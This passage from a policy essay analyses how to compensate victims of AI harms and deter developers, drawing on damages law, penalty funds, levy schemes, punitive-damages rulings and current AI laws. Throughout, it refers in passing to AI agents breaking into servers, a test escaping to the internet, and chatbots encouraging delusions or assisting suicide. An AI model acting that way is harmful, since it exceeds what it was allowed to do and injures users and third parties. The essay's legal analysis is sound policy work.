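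Copyright law made this much easier by setting damages in advance. An infringer ordinarily owes at least $750 per work, and can owe up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate, so no author had to prove how much she had lost from a pirated copy. The pirate libraries' catalogues also identified the books. If a statute fixed a sum for each exposed conversation, a court could compensate a chatbot's users in much the same way, because the developer has their account details. It couldn't compensate owners of hacked servers who don't know that an AI agent was responsible.

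The settlement covers only books that their owners had registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Anthropic allegedly downloaded more than seven million books, many presumably duplicates, so most copies led to no payment. Owners of books the settlement does not cover can still sue, but the court would not hear their objections to the deal. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) describes those objections as the most substantial.

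Even so, the payment is probably large enough to deter. It comes to about $214 for each of the seven million copies. A company that saw only a one-in-four chance of paying would still expect to pay about $54 a copy on average, more than the price of most novels.

### Paying one company's victims with another's penalty

A class action can pay victims only if the defendant has money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that polices lenders and other consumer finance companies, can compensate people even when the company that cheated them is bankrupt, because since 2010 it has pooled its penalties in a Civil Penalty Fund. According to CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund*, victims in any case with a penalty can receive money from the pool, up to the amount of their loss that nobody else has covered. They can't apply, because the bureau decides which groups qualify.

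The largest case involved Lexington Law, a credit-repair business that had gone bankrupt, whose customers had about $2.6 billion of losses that the fund could cover. CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund and Bureau-Administered Redress Annual Report* (2026) records $1.83 billion in payments to 4.2 million of these customers, an average of $435. Most of that money must have come from other companies' penalties, the largest by far being the $1.7 billion that Wells Fargo agreed to pay in 2022. As of May 2025, about $694 million of the customers' losses still had no money set aside to cover them.

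The award need not depend on the size of the penalty. Synapse, a payments middleman whose collapse cut people off from their savings, agreed to a penalty of $1. The penalty made its customers eligible for compensation, and in November 2025 the bureau set aside $46.2 million for them.

Victims can wait many years to be paid. In May 2025 the bureau set aside $31.4 million for people who had borrowed from the lender Integrity Advance in 2011 and 2012, and it expected to start paying them the following fiscal year. In the six cases it finished in fiscal 2025, it had set aside $80.3 million and sent out $35.8 million, of which recipients claimed about 62%. Just over a quarter of the money set aside therefore reached victims. Unused money returns to the pool for other victims.

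The pool now has almost no money left for new cases. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that it held $422 million in uncommitted funds at the end of September 2025, but the bureau's own report lists only $47.3 million as available for new cases, and nearly all of that went to the Synapse case. The bureau collected $175.7 million in penalties in fiscal 2025, less than $8 million of it after January.

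*Report Outlines How Trump CFPB Gave 'Corporate Pardons' to Companies* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes a Guardian analysis which found that the administration had almost entirely abandoned consumer protection lawsuits while complaints surged. *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) reports that by late September 2026 three federal judges had ruled against the administration's attempt to halt the bureau's funding. Courts can hardly make an agency sue anyone, though, even when they keep it open. An AI fund financed by penalties would also depend on the agency's willingness to sue, and would run short just when lax enforcement was letting harms grow.

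### Funds that an industry pays into

A levy brings in money whether or not a regulator wins cases. The table compares three American levy-funded schemes with New Zealand's general one.

| Scheme | Who pays in | Who can claim | Speed | What victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine injury programme | Vaccine makers, through a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against | People whom a covered vaccine has injured | Often two years or more | Medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain, with legal fees on top |
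| Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund | Oil companies, at nine cents a barrel in recent years, plus polluters | People whom the polluter has not paid within 90 days | Usually months for simple claims | Proven losses, up to a limit for each spill |
| Price-Anderson nuclear scheme | Reactor owners, through insurance and then a charge after an accident | Anyone a nuclear accident harms | Days for evacuation costs after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 | Proven losses, until about $16 billion runs out |
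| New Zealand accident compensation | Employers, earners, motorists and taxpayers | Anyone injured by accident there, visitors included | 21 days for a decision on a simple claim | Treatment and 80% of lost earnings |

The vaccine programme has the most useful way of handling uncertain causes. Officials publish a table of injuries and time limits, and if a patient has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus shot, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. Patients with other injuries must prove that the vaccine caused them. But the tax is the same for a safe vaccine as for a risky one, and people must go through the programme before they can sue a manufacturer. The programme therefore gives manufacturers little incentive to take care, and the United States relies on its drug regulator to keep vaccines safe.

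The oil fund leaves more of the cost with the polluter. If a polluter refuses to compensate a fishing crew, the fund pays the crew, takes over its claim and pursues the polluter for the money. It also pays when nobody can tell which ship leaked. An AI fund could likewise pay the victims of an untraced intrusion, then recover the money if a developer's transcripts later revealed the source.

Under the Price-Anderson Act, each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country can owe up to roughly $160 million per reactor. This gives owners a reason to worry about one another's plants. After the Three Mile Island accident, they set up an institute to inspect the plants, though fear of new regulation and of losing public support must also have motivated them. No accident has yet triggered these payments.

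### What happens to care?

Drivers provide the most evidence on how people behave when someone else compensates their victims. Starting in 1971, some American states adopted no-fault motor insurance, under which injured people claim from their own insurer and can sue the other driver only over serious injuries.

*Insurance, Liability, and Accidents* (Landes, 1982) estimated that no-fault car insurance laws had raised fatal accidents by between 2% and 15%, with the largest increases in states that blocked the most lawsuits. However, a state with a growing accident problem might be more likely to adopt no-fault. *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, 2001) allowed for this in data from 1982 to 1994 and still found more deaths under no-fault. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia,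 2004) used data from 1970 to 1998 and put the increase in deaths at about 6%.

In a 2001 study for RAND, the economist David Loughran compared accident trends in states with and without no-fault and found no significant effect. One reason studies disagree is that most states that adopted no-fault did so between 1971 and 1976, when an oil crisis and a national speed limit were also changing how Americans drove. No-fault also removed only a modest threat, since insured drivers had mainly risked a higher premium.

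In 1974, New Zealand replaced most injury suits with a single public scheme. A royal commission had reported in 1967 that lawsuits and insurance used up $40 in costs for every $60 that reached accident victims. In 1985, the legal scholar Craig Brown found no sign that the change had raised road deaths. The economist Ian McEwin compared New Zealand with the Australian states in 1989 and concluded that abolishing the right to sue had raised road deaths by about 16%. The oil shock and a cut in the speed limit came within months of the scheme's start, and could easily hide an increase of that size in a simple before-and-after comparison.

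Both sets of findings need care when applied to AI. Reckless drivers risk dying in a crash, which discourages recklessness regardless of the law, while a developer's staff are in no danger when its agent breaks into a server. Deterring developers therefore depends more on financial liability, and removing it could have a larger effect than it had on the roads.

But these studies mostly measure what happens when the injurer pays less and nothing makes up the difference. American workers' compensation, which also pays regardless of fault, charges large employers more if their workers get hurt more often. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that job deaths would be at least a fifth higher without workers' compensation.

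New Zealand has had to rebuild this pressure separately from compensation. In 2013 a government taskforce, set up after 29 men died in the Pike River coal mine, reported a workplace death rate about twice Australia's and blamed weak regulation, among other things. Parliament then raised the maximum fine for a company to NZ$3 million and kept the ban on insurance against such fines. Injured workers still claim from the accident scheme, and employers pay the fines.

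### Designing a fund for AI harms

*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020; first circulated in 2019) proposes "AI guarantee schemes", modelled on the funds that repay depositors when a bank fails. The schemes would pay victims when the harm was unforeseeable or when suing would be too costly or complicated. They are meant to fill a gap in the law, since courts generally hold people liable only for harm they could have foreseen, and some AI systems behave in ways that nobody could have foreseen.

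Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose no-fault compensation schemes, with each industry's existing regulator running its own. Companies would have to join, because otherwise the riskiest would be the most eager to join. They would pay in advance according to their risk. A victim who accepted an award would give up the right to sue. Erdélyi and Erdélyi acknowledge that no-fault schemes encourage carelessness and usually pay only part of the loss, and they leave open which losses the schemes should cover.

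The claims process comes from Pearl, who proposed a fund for people hurt by self-driving cars. A tax on buyers and sellers of the cars would finance it, and manufacturers that joined would have to share crash data and help improve designs. That condition would be valuable for frontier AI, because a fund that receives every claim can detect a fault that no single victim would recognise.

Later proposals protect developers more explicitly or involve the government. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would shield developers from tort liability for their customers' misuse if the developers met the standards of a private body overseen by the government. Victims of that misuse would lose their richest defendant, so lawmakers who adopted the plan would have a strong reason to add a compensation fund, much as Congress did for vaccines. *Underwriting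 the Agent Economy* (2026) would have the industry pay for part of a catastrophe before the government stepped in.

Any such fund would have to decide which losses AI had caused. Suppose companies suffer 10,000 server intrusions a year, 1,000 of them by AI agents and the rest by human hackers. Investigators recognise 80% of the agents' intrusions but also blame agents for 5% of the human hackers' intrusions. The fund would pay 800 genuine claims and 450 mistaken ones, so 36% of its payments would go to victims of human hackers, while 200 victims of AI agents would get nothing.

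A presumption of causation like the one for tetanus shots would help with claims that fit a known pattern, such as an intrusion that matches the time and target in a developer's transcript. New Zealand avoids the question of causation by covering accidents whatever their cause, but it excludes most illnesses. It covers mental harm mainly when a physical injury, a sexual crime or a traumatic event at work caused it, so a teenager distressed by a chatbot would probably get nothing.

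Setting the levy is just as hard. If five developers with equal revenue split the fund's costs equally, a $4 million safeguard that spared victims $10 million of harm would save the developer only $2 million in levies, so the developer wouldn't buy it. Basing each developer's levy on its own incident record would fix this, but it would also give developers a reason to hide incidents or stop looking for them. A levy based on things that inspectors can check directly, such as how an agent's internet access is restricted, would avoid much of that problem. A separate penalty with a discount for reporting would too, provided the fund kept the right to recover its costs from a developer that didn't report.

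A fund that works well will also accumulate money, which governments are tempted to use for other purposes. Federal criminal fines finance the US Crime Victims Fund, but Congress caps what the fund can spend each year and for years used the unspent balance to offset other spending. Automatic budget cuts withheld $10 million from the CFPB's fund in fiscal 2025, although that money will be available to victims later. Neglect can do as much damage, as when Congress let the oil tax lapse at the end of 1994 and did not restore it until 2006.

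Charging developers only after an incident, as Price-Anderson does with reactor owners, would avoid building up a fund that could be diverted to other uses. Erdélyi and Erdélyi prefer to collect in advance, partly because this makes it easier to match each company's levy to its risk and partly because the industry would probably think it fairer. They also note that a charge after a disaster can add to the payers' financial difficulties. The nuclear charge is spread over dozens of reactors, most of them owned by large utilities, whereas frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and the one that caused the disaster might be the first to stop paying.

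## Which penalties beyond compensation do courts allow?

American courts can make a defendant pay more than the victim lost, but the Constitution limits how much more. The Supreme Court set most of those limits between 1996 and 2008.

### From BMW to Exxon

In *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a $2 million punitive award that was 500 times the plaintiff's loss. Dr Ira Gore had bought a new BMW in Alabama in 1990 and learned nine months later that the company had repainted part of it before the sale. He proved a loss of $4,000. The jury heard that BMW had sold 983 repainted cars as new across the country and added $4 million in punitive damages, which Alabama's highest court halved. The justices told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm the plaintiff suffered or might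 have suffered, and what civil penalties the law sets for similar conduct, which in Alabama was a $2,000 fine. They added that a higher ratio of punitive damages to harm may be justified when "the injury is hard to detect" or hard to put a price on, as is true of many AI harms.

In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court set a rough limit on punitive damages relative to compensation. Curtis Campbell had caused a fatal crash, and his insurer, State Farm, refused to settle for the $50,000 his policy covered. State Farm told Campbell and his wife that their assets were safe, then told them after they lost at trial that they might want to put their house up for sale. It eventually paid the whole judgment, but the Campbells sued and won $1 million for their distress plus $145 million in punitive damages. The Court threw out the punitive award, saying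 that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages will satisfy the Constitution, and that one to one may be the limit when compensation is already substantial.

Utah's highest court had used the logic of the damage multiplier to defend the $145 million, citing testimony that State Farm's secretive conduct would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. Taken literally, that would justify a payment of $50 billion. The Supreme Court replied that the argument had little to do with the harm the Campbells suffered, although the same opinion repeats the passage in *Gore* about injuries that are hard to detect. The two statements do not necessarily conflict, because the Utah courts had relied on 20 years of State Farm's practices across the country, most of them unrelated to claims like the Campbells'. The figure was therefore weak evidence of the chance of escaping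 liability for this wrong.

In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a jury award of $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages to the widow of Jesse Williams, a smoker. Her lawyer had asked the jury to think about how many other people like Williams there had been in Oregon. The Court held that a jury may consider harm to people outside the lawsuit when it judges how reprehensible the conduct was, but may not punish the defendant for that harm. It reasoned that Philip Morris could not defend itself against absent smokers, some of whom might have known the risks, and that the jury could only guess how many there were.

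This ruling comes close to forbidding the multiplier. Suppose AI agents from one developer do $1 million of damage to each of ten businesses, and only one business traces the source. If a jury multiplies that business's loss by ten because the other nine went uncompensated, it is punishing the developer for harm to businesses outside the lawsuit. But a jury could reach the same $10 million, with support from *Gore*, by reasoning that this business had only a one-in-ten chance of tracing the source. Much may therefore depend on how the judge words the jury instruction.

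The U.S. Supreme Court's *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008) concerned the tanker *Exxon Valdez*, whose captain had been drinking and left the bridge shortly before it ran aground off Alaska. The jury ordered $5 billion in punitive damages, and an appeals court halved it. The Supreme Court allowed $507.5 million, the same as the compensatory damages. It was more concerned about unpredictable awards than about the typical one. In one large study of jury trials, the median punitive award was 0.62 times the compensation, but the mean was 2.9 times and the standard deviation was almost 14. The Court took the median as a sign of what juries thought reasonable in cases without exceptional blame, and set the limit a little above it.

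Hersch and Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages by Numbers*, find no sound scientific basis for that limit. A median is also an odd choice for a ceiling, since half of all awards are above it. But the decision leaves room for courts to exceed the limit in AI cases. It applies only to maritime law, and the Court distinguished spills that were bound to attract prosecutors and lawsuits from wrongs that are unlikely to be detected.

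### What is left of the multiplier

If the detection probability is 5%, the 1/*p* rule requires the developer to pay 20 times the harm, with compensation equal to the harm and punitive damages of 19 times the harm. If punitive damages are instead nine times compensation, the developer pays ten times the harm in one case out of 20, so its expected liability is half the harm it causes. A punitive ratio of *r* to one is enough to make up for missed cases only if the detection probability is at least 1/(1 + *r*). The table shows the state limits the Court listed in *Exxon*, and some states have changed theirs since.

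| Highest punitive ratio | Where it applied in 2008 | Lowest detection probability it offsets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | Maritime cases like *Exxon*; Colorado | 50% |
| 2 to 1 | Most injury cases in Ohio | 33% |
| 3 to 1 | The commonest state ratio | 25% |
| 5 to 1 | Missouri, if above $500,000 | 17% |
| 9 to 1 | The constitutional limit in most cases | 10% |

Virginia capped punitive damages at $350,000 whatever the harm, and Nebraska banned them altogether.

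Calandrillo argues that a ceiling of about ten times the harm makes no economic sense, because the right multiplier depends on how often the defendant escapes liability. Several federal judges have accepted the reasoning behind this multiplier. Craswell includes Justice Breyer, who discussed it in *Gore* and later wrote the decision in *Philip Morris*.

A careless developer might owe no punitive damages, since most states require recklessness or malice. When courts review an award, they also consider whether the harm was physical and whether the defendant disregarded people's safety, had done the same thing before or acted deceitfully. A developer that forgot to forbid its model from submitting forms would score low on all of these. Calandrillo, like Polinsky and Shavell, would drop the requirement of recklessness or malice, but no American court can do so while following the Supreme Court's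 tests.

Courts also compare punitive awards with civil penalties. If a legislature sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for an AI incident, a developer can cite that figure against a punitive award of $100 million. A low public penalty may therefore hold down punitive awards in private suits.

Courts may count harm that nearly happened when they set damages, and in 1993 the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million award on that basis. But the Court made clear in *Philip Morris* that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts. This is a further obstacle to near-miss damages of the kind Weil proposes, because it excludes most of the harm a catastrophe would cause.

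Legislatures have more freedom than juries to set damages above compensation. In 2012 a federal appeals court upheld damages of $222,000 against Jammie Thomas-Rasset for sharing 24 songs online, or $9,250 a song, thousands of times the price of a download. The court refused to apply the *Gore* tests because Congress had set the range of damages in advance, so she had notice of what she might owe. A statute that fixed a sum for each concealed intrusion by an AI agent could avoid the *Gore* tests in the same way, although the plaintiff would receive the whole sum unless the statute divided it.

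### Sharing the award with the state

Some states have split-award statutes, which send part of a punitive award to the treasury or a public fund. These laws are the closest thing to a test of decoupled liability in private lawsuits. The table shows the main examples.

| State | State's share of punitive damages | What became of the statute |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | One-third | Struck down in 1991 |
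| Florida | 60%, later 35% | Upheld in 1992, lapsed in 1995 |
| Georgia | 75%, in product liability cases | Upheld in 1993 |
| Indiana | 75% | Upheld in 2003 |
| Iowa | At least 75%, unless the defendant targeted the plaintiff | Upheld in 1991 |
| Missouri | Half, after legal fees | Upheld in 1997 |
| New York | 20% | Lapsed in 1994 |
| Oregon | 60%, later 70% | Upheld in 2002 |
| Utah | Half of anything above $20,000 | Struck down in 2005 |

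Plaintiffs argued that the state was taking their property when it claimed a share of their punitive damages. Colorado's highest court agreed in *Kirk v. Denver Publishing*. The statute expressly gave the state no interest in the claim until payment was due, so the whole award belonged to the plaintiff before the state took a third of it. Indiana's highest court reached the opposite result in *Cheatham v. Pohle*. It reasoned that nobody has a right to punitive damages, so the legislature could limit the plaintiff's ownership to a quarter of them. Careful drafting can therefore avoid the problem in most states.

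A state's share of punitive damages can be large. In *Philip Morris*, Oregon's courts reinstated the full punitive award, which was almost 100 times the compensation, and the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the company's last appeal in 2009. Two years later, Oregon's highest court ordered Philip Morris to pay the state its 60% share.

Most cases settle, however, and under the statutes the state generally gets nothing from a settlement. Suppose a trial would certainly end in $1 million of compensation and $3 million of punitive damages, and would cost each side $200,000. Without a split, the plaintiff would accept any offer above $3.8 million and the defendant would pay up to $4.2 million. If the state takes 75% of the punitive damages, the defendant would still pay up to $4.2 million, but the plaintiff would accept anything above $1.55 million. The split therefore greatly widens the range of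 settlements both sides would accept and lowers its midpoint from $4 million to about $2.9 million.

The economists Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum modelled settlement bargaining in *Found Money?* (2003), with one side knowing more than the other about the strength of the case. In their model, split awards lead to fewer trials and smaller settlements, which saves legal costs but makes harm cheaper for the defendant. Claudia Landeo and Maxim Nikitin extended the analysis to safety in 2006 and found that firms take less care when the plaintiff's share is smaller. Split-award statutes provide only half of Polinsky and Che's arrangement, because they reduce what the plaintiff receives without changing what the defendant is ordered to pay.

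Landeo, Nikitin and Linda Babcock tested the bargaining in a laboratory experiment published in 2007. Participants played plaintiffs and defendants, negotiating with or without a split award. With the split, significantly fewer disputes went unresolved, defendants lost less, and plaintiffs ended up with less. The experiment supports the theory about settlement, but it is much weaker evidence about disputes with real companies, where lawyers work for a share of the award and the companies have reputations to protect.

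*Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (Sharkey, 2003) proposed a different purpose for the state's share. It argued that part of a large award should go into a fund from which people harmed by the same conduct, but not in court, could claim compensation. The previous year, Ohio's highest court had divided an award without a statute providing for it. A health insurer had wrongly refused to pay for a woman's cancer treatment. The court cut the punitive damages from $49 million to $30 million, gave her widower $10 million, and sent the rest, after legal fees, to a cancer research fund.

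Societal damages would suit an AI shopping assistant that cost each of a million users $20, because one lawsuit could recover all the losses. Sharkey's article came out four years before *Philip Morris*, though, so it could not take that decision into account. Societal damages arguably compensate absent victims rather than punish the developer for harming them, but the developer would still have had no chance to contest those victims' claims, which was one of the Court's main objections. A class action avoids this problem by bringing the absent victims into the case.

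### Fines and the right to a jury

Penalties collected by a public agency face different limits from punitive damages. One is the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees a jury in many federal civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not use in-house judges to impose a $300,000 penalty for securities fraud, because securities fraud resembles claims that juries have traditionally decided.

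The decision raised doubts about every federal agency that issues fines. Two years later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) defended fines of about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon for failing to protect customers' location data. Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026) reports that the agency won eight to one. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that an FCC order does not settle what a company owes. If the company refuses to pay, the government must prove its case from the beginning to a jury before it can collect.

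A federal AI regulator could investigate incidents in the same way and propose a penalty that the developer may pay or fight in court. The government would have to be ready to take hard cases to trial, which lowers the chance that a developer ends up paying. In *Tull v. United States* (1987), a Clean Water Act case, the Supreme Court held that a jury decides whether the defendant broke the law, but a judge may set the penalty. That would suit a damage multiplier, which a judge could take from a published formula. State agencies have more freedom because the Seventh Amendment does not bind the states, although many state constitutions have their own jury guarantees.

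The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, and since 2019 the Supreme Court has applied that ban to the states. In the leading case, Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the United States with $357,144 in cash without declaring it, and the government wanted to keep all of it. In 1998 the Court held that taking the full amount would be grossly disproportionate to the offence, because the money was lawful and the maximum fine under the sentencing guidelines was $5,000.

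A developer that hid a minor AI incident would make the same argument. In the earlier example with a 2% chance of detection, it takes a penalty of $49 million to make reporting worthwhile. A court would compare that sum with the gravity of the offence, and it is uncertain how far a regulator may raise a penalty to make up for the low chance of detection. The Court also said that judgments about punishment belong first to the legislature, so a statute that tied the penalty to the difficulty of detection would be easier to defend than a multiplier chosen by an agency.

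In 1989, the Supreme Court decided that the ban on excessive fines does not cover punitive damages in ordinary private lawsuits. The Court relied on the government having not brought the case and having no right to any of the money. A state that takes 75% of a punitive award does have a right to some of the money, so decoupling in a private lawsuit could expose the award to an additional constitutional challenge.

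### Who can sue without a loss

Congress can entitle people to a fixed sum for each violation of a law, but only those who suffered actual harm can claim it in federal court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals, and had sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that only those 1,853 could sue for damages over the false flags. Nobody outside the bureau had seen the false entries for the other 6,332, and a risk of future harm was not enough for them to sue.

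If a developer exposed the private conversations of 50,000 users and outsiders opened those of 10,000, a law that promised each user $100 would cost the developer $5 million. Under *TransUnion*, however, perhaps only those 10,000 could sue in federal court, which would reduce the total there to $1 million. The others might sue in state courts, which set their own rules about who can bring a case. The developer may have been equally careless towards all 50,000, so paying only those 10,000 weakens deterrence unless a public authority seeks a penalty for the rest. *TransUnion* does not limit such a penalty, and it does not prevent a private group from seeking one for the Treasury, as Friends of the Earth did against Laidlaw, provided the violation affects the group's members.

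### Compensation only, with fines on top

Most of continental Europe keeps penalties separate from victim compensation by not allowing punitive damages. France, Germany, Austria and Switzerland do not recognise them, according to the Supreme Court's survey in *Exxon*. England allows them in a few situations, including when the defendant expected to profit by more than it would owe in compensation. A developer that knowingly skipped a test to release a model a month early might meet that condition. But English awards are small, and a 1998 decision treated £50,000 as the most a court should order against the police in punitive damages.

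European Union law often requires sanctions to be "dissuasive", but a report on European law cited in Visscher's *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages* rejects reading this as support for larger awards. Visscher also cites a Spanish report that treats compensation as the only proper goal of damages. Visscher instead sees compensation as a means of making injurers careful. Where compensation alone gives them too little reason to take care, some further incentive is needed.

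In Europe, the penalty beyond compensation is usually a public fine. After strangers collected the personal details of about 533 million Facebook users, the Irish data protection authority fined the site's owner, Meta, €265 million in 2022. Two years later, Germany's highest civil court ruled that a user could claim compensation merely for losing control of the data, and suggested about €100. The fine came to about 50 cents per affected user. Compensation would have been about 200 times as large if every user had claimed €100, but few did. European courts let more people claim for minor privacy losses than American courts do, but small awards give people little reason to sue, so deterrence depends on how large a fine the regulator is willing to impose.

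American punitive awards can also be hard to enforce in Europe. In 1992 the same German court enforced the compensatory part of a California judgment but not its $400,000 in punitive damages. Italy's highest court has since accepted such awards in principle, but an American victim who sued a developer with assets only in Germany would probably collect little beyond compensation.

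## Who pays and who receives under today's AI laws and bills?

California, New York and the European Union have laws aimed at the most capable AI models. All three let a public authority collect a penalty, but none gives any of the money to victims. Most of the liability bills in Congress would instead make it easier for victims to sue. The table shows where each stood in early December 2026. Its last row covers a model bill for legislators to copy, from Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026).

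| Law or bill | Status | What the developer pays, and for what | What victims receive, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking duties on general-purpose models | Nothing from the fine |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products released after 9 December 2026 | Compensation for harm from a defective product | Compensation from the manufacturer for injury and for damage to private property or data |
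| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation, for breaking duties to publish, report and follow its own safety framework | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | Nothing |
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill, September 2025 | Damages, plus civil penalties of unstated size | Damages from the developer, or sometimes from the company using the system |
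| CLAIM Act | House draft, October 2026 | Damages, even if it took reasonable care | Damages from the developer |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill on AI agents | Senate bill, announced September 2026 | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by its agents | Damages from the developer or the user |
| SAFE AI Act | House draft, December 2026 | Civil penalties, plus liability for its models' unintended actions | Compensation from the developer |
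| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Proposal, July 2026 | The whole of any catastrophic harm, plus civil penalties | Damages from any developer in the chain |

Neither the AI LEAD Act nor any enacted law in the table increases the payment because a harm was unlikely to be discovered. Based on descriptions by their sponsors and reporters, the other federal proposals add liability or penalties, but no damage multiplier or fund that uses penalties to compensate victims.

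### Europe's two separate systems

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained them and, for the most capable ones, to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August, and about three weeks later it began asking companies how they were complying. Risto Uuk, the Future of Life Institute's head of European policy, called 2 August the key recent milestone in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

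The Commission can fine a provider that breaks a duty intentionally or negligently, even if nobody suffered harm. The Commission bases the amount on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The Act does not mention the chance of detection. The money goes to the EU's budget.

Victims have to rely on other laws, chiefly the revised Product Liability Directive. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect, even if it was careful. If one company builds another's model into its own product, both can be liable. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the developer disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm. The old directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for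 injuries from identical products, as long as the cap was at least €70 million. The new one has no such cap.

The result is in effect decoupled liability, although nobody designed it that way. The Commission can fine a developer without considering victims' losses, and courts can compensate victims whether or not it has issued a fine. This resembles the arrangement Polinsky and Che described, but with large gaps in compensation.

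- A user whom an AI system physically injures can claim, and so can one who develops a medically recognised psychological illness. A teenager whom a chatbot distresses without making ill cannot.
- A user whose medical history leaks has no claim under the directive for the loss of privacy alone. European data protection law offers compensation, but the German court's suggested €100 shows how little that can be.
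- A shopper whom an AI assistant steers to worse deals has lost only money, which the directive does not cover.
- A company whose server an AI agent breaks into cannot use the directive at all, because only individuals can claim. It usually has to prove fault under national law.

The AI Act lets consumer associations bring collective actions over breaches, but they can obtain money only where another law already gives consumers a claim. Collective actions therefore make existing rights cheaper to enforce but don't create new rights to compensation.

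In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped the hacked company. A claimant would have had to show that the developer broke a legal duty meant to prevent that kind of harm, and that the AI system's output caused the loss. The court could then have presumed that the breach led to the output, the step that is hardest for an outsider to prove. The directive would not have helped a company that never learned who broke in, because that company could not have traced its loss to the system. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

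This year's incidents have revived the argument. Uuk told Jahangir that several members of the European Parliament, including Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, see gaps in the law that leave the public and European businesses exposed when companies run harmful experiments. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice president for technology, repeatedly told a summit in Dublin in October that the AI Act was enough to handle the risks of autonomous agents.

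Virkkunen may be right about prevention, since the Commission can demand information and order changes. But the AI Act does not compensate anyone, and both European laws are weakest on testing. The Product Liability Directive does not cover a product that its maker has neither put on the market nor put into service. The AI Act exempts research and testing before release, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Lawyers could dispute whether a test that reached the internet through a misconfiguration counts as real-world testing.

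### State penalties

California's legislature tried to impose a much heavier penalty in 2024. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. If a developer's violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $50 million and $150 million.

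A regulator can work out that cost from the market price of cloud computing, so the formula doesn't require estimating the harm in money. It shares a weakness with penalties based on turnover, since the ceiling would have been the same for a small theft as for a blackout. The bill partly offset this by letting the attorney general also seek damages, including punitive damages. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

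Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how state legislators then moved away from liability and towards transparency, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 a year after the veto. Its penalties depend on the severity of the violation and are capped at $1 million each, a tenth of the lowest ceiling in SB 1047. The law applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and only the attorney general can seek penalties. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with penalties of up to $10 million, and $30 million for a repeat violation, but later amendments cut both by 90%. The act gives victims no right to sue over violations.

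Both laws penalise the breach of a duty, whether or not harm follows, so a developer could owe $1 million for publishing a false safety statement even if its model hurt nobody. If it met every duty, it would owe nothing under either law, even for a disaster its model caused. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or property damage would come from a single incident. Losses of $20 each for a million shoppers therefore fall outside those laws.

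These ceilings leave almost no room for a damage multiplier. The earlier example of server intrusions produced a multiplier of 40, which a $1 million ceiling allows only for harms of $25,000 or less. The EU's ceiling for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million, which allows the same multiplier for harms of up to €7.5 million.

Victims in both states can still sue under ordinary tort law. SB 53 may help them a little, because a plaintiff could use a developer's breach of its own published framework as evidence of carelessness.

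### The attorneys general and OpenAI

States can also use older consumer protection laws, which allow a penalty and compensation in the same case. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June and eight state attorneys general sued on October 14. They allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

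Under Florida's consumer protection law, the state can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and the attorney general can recover consumers' actual damages on their behalf. If a court counted 20,000 wilful violations, the penalty could reach $200 million. Users would not have to notice the harm, trace it or hire a lawyer, so such a suit suits harm spread thinly across many people better than any of the AI laws.

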